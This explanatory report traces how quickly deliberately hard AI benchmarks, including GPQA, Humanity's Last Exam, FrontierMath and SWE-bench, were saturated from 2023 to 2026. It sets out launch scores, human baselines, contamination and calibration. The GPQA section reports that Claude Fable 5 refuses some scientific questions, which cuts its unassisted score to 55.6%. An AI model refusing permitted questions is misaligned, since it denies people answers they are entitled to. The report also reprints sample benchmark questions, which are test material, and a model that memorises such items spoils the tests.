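# How fast deliberately hard AI benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2026

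## What makes a benchmark deliberately hard, and when has it fallen?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, puzzles or programming work, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and policymakers use them too. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models.

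Some benchmarks are deliberately designed so that the best models of the day will fail. Five families of these benchmarks stand out from late 2023 to 2026, covering graduate-level science (GPQA), expert knowledge across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) and real software repairs (SWE-bench). On most of them, the top score rose from very low to near the maximum within one to three years.

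### Why the older tests ran out

Benchmarks were already short-lived before 2023. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, reported that models had overtaken people on GLUE, a 2018 language test, within a year. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, also lasted about a year. They introduced a much broader test, MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free sources. Guessing among the four options yields 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question answering, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

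By mid-2024, strong models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored about 88% on MMLU, so it was of little use for choosing among them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models scored above 90% on MMLU and gave this as the reason for building a harder benchmark. Top models were also already above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems, when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced their new problems in *FrontierMath*.

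### How designers made tests hard

One way to make a benchmark hard is to ask what only specialists know. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Requiring obscure knowledge does little to make a benchmark hard if the answers are on a web page. David Rein and colleagues, who made GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), tested its questions on people to check that they were Google-proof. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65%. Skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, nine points above guessing.

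Adversarial filtering means keeping only questions that current models get wrong. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on several frontier models. About 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged attempts produced questions that the models answered incorrectly, and these went on to human reviewers. The scores at publication were therefore low partly because of this selection, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

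Designers can also keep tasks private, as a held-out set, so that nobody can train a model on them. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems from scratch, and the launch announcement included only five samples. The problems are not fully private, though, because OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions withheld for checking. It is also unclear whether privacy makes a benchmark last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones, but only four were private, too few to answer the question.

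Other benchmarks require many steps or actions. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model has to change the program so that its tests pass. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the code to change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, counted 438,000 lines of code in the average project, while the average human fix touched about 33 lines.

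ARC-AGI takes almost the opposite approach, with tasks that are easy for people but unlike anything in a model's training data. AI researcher François Chollet designed puzzles that each show a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so recalling text from the internet helps very little.

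Deliberately hard benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark cheaply and in bulk. Besiroglu and colleagues asked for large numbers or complex mathematical objects as answers, which left less than a 1% chance of a lucky guess. A contributor to the hardest set of FrontierMath problems recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that even the most abstract question had to end in a single exact number of some 20 digits or more. Such a format excludes proofs, essays and open-ended research, however difficult its questions become.

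### The five families

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Builder | Launch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 2019; new versions in 2025 and 2026 | Coloured-grid puzzles | François Chollet; later the ARC Prize Foundation | None published in 2019; about 20% in the first contest, in 2020 |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 software repairs and additions | Princeton University and the University of Chicago | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
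| GPQA | November 2023 | 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | David Rein and colleagues | 39% (GPT-4) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 300 mathematics problems, plus 50 harder ones added in 2025 | Epoch AI, with over 60 mathematicians | Under 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions in over a hundred subjects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 8.0% (o1); 13.4% (o3-mini) on text-only questions |

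A launch score is the best score any AI system had when the benchmark came out. Humanity's Last Exam has two entries because about 14% of its questions require reading images, which o3-mini could not do.

Several of these names cover more than one set of tasks, so a score is hard to use without the name of the set. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public collection of testing code, describes the 448-question set but runs models on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 harder questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* separates the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3 from the 50 of Tier 4. Many SWE-bench results refer to SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up 2024 set of 500 tasks.

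### What goes into a score

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 is an early example. Phan and colleagues found that reasoning models produced far more text per question than other models on Humanity's Last Exam.

Generating that extra text uses test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Users can often turn it up or down, so one model may have several scores. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra twice near the top of its GPQA ranking, at different settings.

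The harness, which many evaluators call a scaffold, is the software around a model in a test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, reports that changing only the harness moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The set-up also affected the launch score of SWE-bench. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems when a keyword search chose the files it saw, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that needed changing.

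Tool use means that a model can use other software while it works, such as a calculator, a programming environment or a search engine. The first models tested on FrontierMath could write and run Python code but still solved less than 2% of the problems. A model with a search engine may find the test itself online. Epoch AI notes that evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites to prevent this.

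Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because the repairs were public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The small difference is weak evidence against contamination in Claude 2, a 2023 model, but it isn't evidence about later models, whose developers could have trained them on the published benchmark.

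A self-reported score is one that the model's own developer measured and published. Epoch AI compared self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for one model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference, with a largest gap of 2.8 points. The margin of error was wide enough that the comparison could have missed gaps of about four points or more. The score counted as Mistral's own came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. GPQA Diamond also needs hardly any harness, so agreement there is weak evidence that self-reported scores on software tests are reliable.

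### Three meanings of "fallen"

The easiest milestone to put a date on is when a model first passes 50%, but a 50% score reflects different amounts of skill on different benchmarks. On a four-option test such as GPQA, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model at 50% has covered a third of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. On FrontierMath, guessing earns almost nothing, so a model at 50% has solved about half the problems.

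A second milestone is the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. This baseline depends heavily on who is tested. On MMLU, crowd workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online scored 34.5%. GPT-3 was already above that score when the test was released, but 46 points below the higher human baseline of 89.8%. The higher figure is partly an estimate, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they could find it and made an educated guess for the remaining subjects. GPQA's human baselines have a similar spread, and GPT-4's 39% at launch was already above the score of non-experts with web access.

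Some benchmarks were released without a human baseline. The FrontierMath announcement gave the time a specialist would need for a problem, in hours or days, but no human score. Every SWE-bench task has a fix that a human contributor wrote, but the launch paper did not test programmers under the same conditions as the models.

The third meaning, saturation, is the state in which top scores are so near the achievable maximum that the test no longer separates the best models. It need not coincide with human level: models can overtake people and still differ clearly from one another. Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea into a number. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by the statistical noise to be expected in it:

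R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of tasks. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise. For a test with 198 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, SE is about 12 points, R is about 0.4 and the index is about 0.85, which counts as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied had high or very high saturation.

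The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of n. Ordinary sampling theory would use n itself, but the authors did not want a few enormous tests to dominate the results. Using n lowers the index in the example from 0.85 to about 0.1, which counts as low. When the authors tested this change across the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, though their ranking hardly changed. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the count.

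The index can also mislead when scores are low. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" only for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. But their calculation uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it would rate the first FrontierMath results, with every model below 2%, as highly saturated. Anyone using the index has to look at the scores as well.

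An evaluator may stop running a test. Vals AI labels its *GPQA Diamond* page "Archived Benchmark" and says it no longer runs new models on the test because performance has saturated.

### Why the ceiling can lie below 100%

The achievable maximum is the highest score a faultless solver could get. It falls below 100% when the answer key is wrong, when a question has more than one defensible answer, or when an automatic check rejects good work. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. A model that always gave the true answer might then score only about 94%. If so, the leading models of that time were much closer to the achievable maximum than their distance from 100% suggests. A score well above that maximum would be suspicious, because the model may have memorised the wrong answers in the key.

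The harder tests have the same weakness, and expert questions are more difficult to check. Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about one in 20. In SWE-bench, the fault is often in the tests that judge a repair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests and vague problem descriptions among the benchmark's faults. A programmer can fix the bug and still fail because the test requires a detail that was missing from the description. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI has since reported that many of the Verified tasks models often fail also have tests that reject working solutions.

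## How fast did models master graduate-level science questions?

When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of its questions correctly. About a year later, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the experts who had checked the questions, and by September 2026 the best models reached about 96%. A few of the official answers may be wrong, so scores may have little or no room left to rise.

### How the authors built the test

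Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions, each with four options. Other people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the same field then tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, with free use of the web, and spent over half an hour on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material.

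Vals AI publishes one sample question with its testing instructions. Two quantum states last for a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and the solver has to choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. Under the uncertainty principle, the shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. The energy of the shorter-lived state is spread over a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than that. A non-specialist could easily look up the principle but may not realise that it applies.

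Almost every recent GPQA score comes from GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. These questions were chosen using only people's answers, so GPT-4's score of 39% was not lowered by adversarial filtering, unlike the launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Whose score is the human baseline?

Several different figures are cited as human-level performance on GPQA. Experts scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, or 74% excluding the questions they flagged in retrospect. Artificial Analysis lists the 65%, along with the non-experts' 34%, beside its results on the Diamond subset, but both Inspect Evals and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* report the 65% as the score on the full set.

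The validators' results on Diamond can't serve as a baseline, because the selection rule fixes them in advance. Taken literally, the rule gives the two experts 100% and the non-experts at most 33%. A fair baseline would need experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which introduces a harder science benchmark called FrontierScience, gives a different expert baseline, 70%. The article does not identify the experts or the questions they answered. A claim that a model outscored experts may therefore mean that it scored above 65%, 70% or 74%, and the choice of baseline mattered in 2024.

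### From 39% to 96%

Models released in 2024 first raised the score to around 50%. Vals AI measured 50.3% for the May version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 53.8% for the November version. In October, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed 65%, the same as the experts' score on the full set. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, which was still well below the experts' score.

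The case for o1 is stronger. Vals AI measured its score at 73.2%, nearly 20 points above GPT-4o's, and no other 2024 model on Vals AI's list exceeds 65%. That score is above the experts' 65% and OpenAI's 70% but just below 74%. AI-Radar's benchmark glossary lists o1 at 77.3%, which would exceed all three.

Models from several developers passed the experts by a wide margin in 2025. In its own runs, Epoch AI measured 84.5% for GPT-5, 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.0% for xAI's Grok 4. In December, OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2. Vals AI measured 91.7% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November.

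Gains were much smaller in 2026. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March, both measured by the models' developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports 96.0% for that model. This is the best result at any effort setting, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to raise a score slightly. Artificial Analysis independently tested two of the settings and got 96.3% and 96.1%. The highest later figure as of 19 November 2026 is 96.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models.

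One of the high scores, 93.2%, came from two models combined. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions as a safety measure, and Vals AI passed these on to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score would have been 55.6% if the refusals had counted as failures. The older model therefore supplied the correct answers to about 75 of the 198 questions. Fable 5 may well have been able to answer them, but the combined score doesn't measure whether it could.

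### Correcting for guesses

Because random guessing earns 25% on GPQA, raw scores make the early models look better than they were. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, which gives:

score = k + (1 − k)/4, and so k = (score − 25%) / 75%

Correcting for the 25% expected from random guessing lowers GPT-4's score from 39% to about 19% (14/75) and a score of 95% to about 93% (70/75). The corrected score therefore rose by a factor of five between those two points, while the raw score rose by a factor of about 2.4. The experts' score falls from 65% to 53%, and the non-experts' falls from 34% to 12%, which shows how little the web helped them.

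The table applies the correction to the outside measurements. The dates are the models' dates, except for Gemini 4 Argon, and some outside tests took place later.

| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (at GPQA's release, November 2023) | – | 39% (GPQA's authors) | 19% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 50.3% (Vals AI) | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 65% | 55% (Epoch AI) | 40% |
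| o1 (2024) | – | 73.2% (Vals AI) | 64% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 87.5% | 87.0% (Epoch AI) | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 92% | 91.7% (Vals AI) | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 94.3% | 95.5% (Vals AI) | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 96.0% | 96.3% (Artificial Analysis) | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (tested November 2026) | – | 96.5% (OpenRouter) | 95% |

On the corrected scale, models gained about 45 points from GPQA's release to o1, another 25 by the end of 2025 and about 6 in 2026. The slowdown is weak evidence about the pace of AI research, because by then there were few questions that models still got wrong.

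The formula assumes blind guessing, but real solvers often rule out an option or two first. Their guesses then succeed more than a quarter of the time, so the corrected score still includes some answers they only partly knew. The formula also fails for models that lose marks over format. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that lacks the required wording, and an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged only 15%, so its corrected score would be below zero.

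### Why nobody can rank the leaders

Even a perfectly run test with 198 questions leaves a good deal to chance. Imagine a model that would get 95% right on an endless supply of similar questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on one set and that long-run figure, is:

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √[0.95 × 0.05 / 198] ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 points

Two standard errors either way cover the range from 92% to 98%. The standard error of the gap between two such models is larger, about 2.2 points, so a convincing lead would have to exceed 4 points. GPT-6 Astra leads the next model on Artificial Analysis's list, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by one point, or two questions.

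The models' ranking depends on who tests them. OpenAI's comparison puts Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, while Vals AI puts Sol ahead, 95.2% to 94.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first on Vals AI's list of 1 September 2026, but the next 23 models are within the margin of error.

This calculation assumes that each model answered a separate random set of questions. Because the models all answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can detect smaller differences, especially when one model misses everything the other misses and a few more. That comparison might separate first place from twentieth, but it is little help in judging a lead of two questions. Running the test many times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, though the result still depends on the same 198 questions.

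The saturation index proposed by Akhtar and colleagues also suggests that the benchmark is saturated. The index is about 0.97 out of 1 for the first and fifth scores on Vals AI's list, 95.5% and 93.9%. Even a stricter version, which uses the number of questions instead of its square root, gives about 0.64.

Scores are noisier lower down the scale. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with different prompts and different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but runs with an identical set-up varied about as much, so the differences were not statistically significant.

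### Can developers' own scores be trusted?

Many of these scores come from companies with a product to sell. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each developer, and found no significant difference. For each model, it subtracted its own average score from the developer's and divided the result by its own standard error, usually 2 to 3 points. In this z-test, a result above about 2 or below about -2 would be significant. The largest was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta reported at 69.8% and Epoch AI measured at 67.0%.

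Epoch AI also considered whether developers might be raising a model's score by asking it the same question many times and submitting the most common answer. It found no sign of this in the results.

The check rules out gross exaggeration for these models, but it is probably too loose to catch smaller differences, because a standard error of 2 to 3 points mostly reflects chance in which questions end up in a test, and here both sides used the same questions. Without the Mistral figure, which was not the company's own, six of the remaining seven scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Seven models are too few to establish a bias, and a difference of one point would hardly change the history.

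The comparison did not cover the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it used the later Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but can't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, when Anthropic reported 94.2% and Vals AI measured 90.2%. Scores near the experts' 65% in 2024 therefore need an outside measurement, but by 2026 nearly every leading model scored far above that level regardless of who ran the test.

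When an outside evaluator gives a low score to a model that anyone can download, the cause may also be a fault at the company hosting it. Many companies host these models, and some are less reliable than others. When Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and one did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally repeats them before publishing a score.

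### Faulty questions and contamination

Diamond's selection rule required two experts to arrive at the official answer, which should remove most bad questions but can't remove all of them. Experts can share a mistake, and two people guessing at random have a 1 in 16 chance of both picking a given option.

The best direct evidence comes from *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which adapted the Diamond questions to test whether people and AI systems can spot wrong reasoning. Its experts reviewed the questions and disagreed with the original question writers on seven, which were marked as unreliable. That leaves 191 of the 198 questions, or 96.5%.

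*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for errors without asking experts. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. It ranked more than 19,000 questions from many benchmarks by how strongly the answers pointed away from the official one, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis as suspect. One asks which of four pitfalls commonly cause hard-to-spot errors in genetic data. The official answer names two of them, and the leading alternative names three.

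The audit flagged six of 165 GPQA questions, or 3.6%, which is close to the share that *FindTheFlaws* marked. The audit is weaker evidence, though, because no specialist checked the six questions, and it treated all GPQA answers as correct because non-experts cannot judge them. Its method also flagged GPQA questions slightly less often than questions in general (4.6%).

If all seven disputed answers are wrong, a faultless solver would score about 96.5%, which the best models have already reached. If most of the seven are correct, the maximum is closer to 100% and the best models still miss a few sound questions. Overall scores can't settle this. It would help to know which questions the leading models miss, because a model marked wrong only on the disputed ones has probably mastered the test.

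Contamination could also have raised the scores, because the questions have been public since 2023. Epoch AI warns that models may have been trained on benchmark questions or similar ones, and it makes visitors to its test logs pass a bot check to keep the logs out of training data. That warning is about benchmarks in general and doesn't show how much contamination has raised GPQA scores. New, unpublished questions of the same kind would be a much better test. Until someone runs that test, a score of 96% is good evidence that a model can produce the official answers, but somewhat weaker evidence of how it would do on new questions.

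### Who has stopped running the test

The main independent evaluators stopped treating GPQA as a useful measure of the best models during 2026. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published in May, credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but calls it clearly saturated. Vals AI has archived the test for the same reason. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA from the Intelligence Index, its combined ranking of models, also citing saturation. The same update doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the ranking harder for developers to game. The later version 5.0.1 of the index also omits GPQA, though the company still publishes GPQA scores on a separate page.

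Developers differ in how they treat GPQA. Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reported 94% and considers the test saturated. Google DeepMind leaves GPQA out of its comparison table for the Gemini 4 models without giving a reason. OpenAI still included it for GPT-6 Astra.

The test remains useful for comparing weaker models, whose scores are still far apart. Google DeepMind reports 84.3% for the largest model in its small, downloadable Gemma 4 family, twice the 42.4% of a similar-sized Gemma 3 model. The smallest Gemma 4 model, designed for devices such as phones, scores 43.4%, about four points above GPT-4's 2023 score.

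## How far have models climbed on Humanity's Last Exam?

When the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tested models in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 got 8% of the questions right. On 24 November 2026, the best score on their leaderboard without search or other tools was 54.8%. The best reported score on HLE-Diamond, a newer selection of 1,000 questions, is 80.2%. Between about 15% and 30% of the exam's official answers may be wrong, depending on the subject and on who checks, so models have less room to improve than these scores suggest.

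### How the organisers built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model testing, began the exam with a public call for questions. They wanted writers who had worked at least five years in a technical job or were at PhD level, because undergraduates' questions had proved too easy for the models. Phan and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a question is probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate can understand it.

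The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The contributors came from over 500 institutions. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions.

The organisers first tested every question automatically on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

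Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the roughly 13,000 questions that passed, in two rounds. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested improvements to its author. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers picked from the highest-rated questions. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which later proved to be a weakness.

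The exam shrank after its release, from 3,000 questions in an early version of Phan and colleagues' paper to 2,500 in the set they fixed on 3 April 2025. They ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people for finding errors, until 21 March 2025, and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also checked questions that a model answered correctly only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find online. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. The revisions hardly changed models' scores.

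The organisers also keep a private set of questions to catch memorisation. A model that had memorised the public questions would do noticeably worse on private ones of the same difficulty. But Phan and colleagues publish no scores on the private set, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

### A sample question

One sample question, from a contributor at Queen Mary University of London, requires no rare facts. Two tokens start on neighbouring points in a network of points joined by links. At each step, a coin toss picks one token, which jumps to a random neighbour of the other token's point. The solver must identify the networks in which the tokens eventually become equally likely to occupy any linked pair of points, wherever they start. The five options are classes of networks, such as all connected ones.

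The original wording is in mathematical notation, so a solver first has to work out this picture. The solver then has to notice that every move is as likely as its reverse, so an even spread, once reached, will last on any network. But the tokens may never reach an even spread if some positions are closed to them, which happens when the network is in separate pieces. It also happens when the points form two groups with links only between the groups, because each token then stays in the group where it began. Only one option, the connected non-bipartite graphs, excludes both cases. A solver who forgets the second case may well choose all connected networks, which is wrong.

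Other questions depend on knowledge that few people have. One gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) quotes a question closer to trivia, which asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. Mathematics is the largest subject, with 41% of the questions.

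### Scores at launch

Phan and colleagues tested eight models for their paper. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not read images, so they have scores only for the questions without images.

| Model | Full exam | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 6.6% |
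| o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | – | 13.4% |

These scores are low partly by design, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were all used in the automatic check. They still scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Phan and colleagues therefore treat small changes near zero as poor evidence of progress.

The question selection cannot fully explain the low scores, because Grok 2 was not used in it and still scored only 3.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini was not used in it either and scored highest. Its lead came mostly from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% on text-only questions, compared with 7.4% for o1. In the humanities it scored 5.2%, below o1's 8.8%.

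### The full exam without tools

Published scores fall into four separate tracks: the full exam without tools, the text-only questions without tools, runs with tools, and HLE-Diamond. The full exam without tools is the best documented, because the organisers run the models themselves and publish the results on a leaderboard that Scale AI hosts. Another model, o3-mini, marks the answers against the official ones.

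Phan and colleagues updated their table on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 was released, and GPT-5 led it with 25.3%, three times o1's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, reached 37.5%. By 1 May 2026, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led Phan and colleagues' results with 46.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3% and Meta's Muse Spark at 40.6%.

The first score above 50% on this leaderboard came later in 2026, though the organisers had called it plausible by the end of 2025. The 24 November copy lists one model at 54.8%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The next five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, score between 44.3% and 46.5% and are statistically tied.

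In August 2026, independent tests by Artificial Analysis found similar scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. The Fable 5 run used Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, as in Vals AI's GPQA test. Artificial Analysis uses its own set-up, so its results can be used to check the organisers' table but not to extend it.

Some published scores are higher than the organisers' own for models of the same period. Google reported 48.4% without tools for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends extra computation on each problem, which Live Science listed as the record on 12 February 2026. In the same month, SciTechDaily reported roughly 40–50% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Phan and colleagues measured 34.4%. Different settings for reasoning effort could produce a gap of that size. Using a different model to mark the answers could also change some borderline results, but would probably shift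 the score by no more than five points.

### Text-only questions without tools

Leaving out the questions with images makes little difference by itself to a model's result, as o1's two launch scores show. The text-only track exists mainly so that models without vision can be tested.

In the text-only table that Phan and colleagues published in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranks first with 15.5%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 15.4% and an updated DeepSeek-R1 with 14.0%. These were leading models among those that anyone can download. The table covers only models that cannot read images, so the small rise from o3-mini's 13.4% to 15.5% doesn't show what the strongest models could do on text, and the table can't show when a model first scored above 50%.

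### What tools add

In February 2025 OpenAI reported 26.6% for deep research, a system that searches the web and runs code, often for many minutes, before it answers. That was about twice o3-mini's text-only score and slightly above GPT-5's score without tools six months later. In July 2025 xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, using tools on text-only questions. No model scored that high in the organisers' table, which covers the full exam without tools, until at least nine months later.

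Search can supply a rare fact, and code can carry out a long calculation without errors. But these comparisons overstate the effect of the tools, because deep research also used a newer model and far more computation than the models in the launch table.

The organisers used the search models of early 2025, versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, to look for easily searchable questions. A later system that opens dozens of pages may find answers those models missed. It may also find the exam itself if the tester has not blocked the sites where it appears.

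Websites that collect scores from many sources often put them all in one column. In May 2026 one such site, LLM Stats, listed Muse Spark at 58.4%, nearly 18 points above the organisers' result for a model of that name. It ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first, at 64.7%. A history of the exam should include these scores only with the conditions under which the developers obtained them.

### Does a model's confidence match its results?

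The organisers ask each model to state how confident it is in every answer, from 0% to 100%. They then sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. The calibration error combines the differences:

calibration error = √[Σ (n/N) × (confidence − accuracy)²]

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers. A model has an error of zero if it is right on 50% of the answers it gives with 50% confidence, 80% of those it gives with 80% confidence, and so on.

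At launch the errors ranged from 73 to 89 points because models stated near-certainty in answers that were almost always wrong. The errors have since fallen, but part of that fall follows automatically from higher scores. A model that claims complete certainty every time has an error of 100 minus its score, so its error shrinks as it gets more questions right. The last column of the table gives 100 minus each model's score for comparison.

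| Model | Score | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 (launch) | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, 24 November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, 24 November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

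Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is almost what it would be if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. The November leader is not much better, so most of its apparent improvement over o1 comes from knowing more answers. The second-place model's score is practically the same as Gemini's, but its error is less than half as large. Better calibration is therefore possible at this level, but it doesn't come automatically with a higher score.

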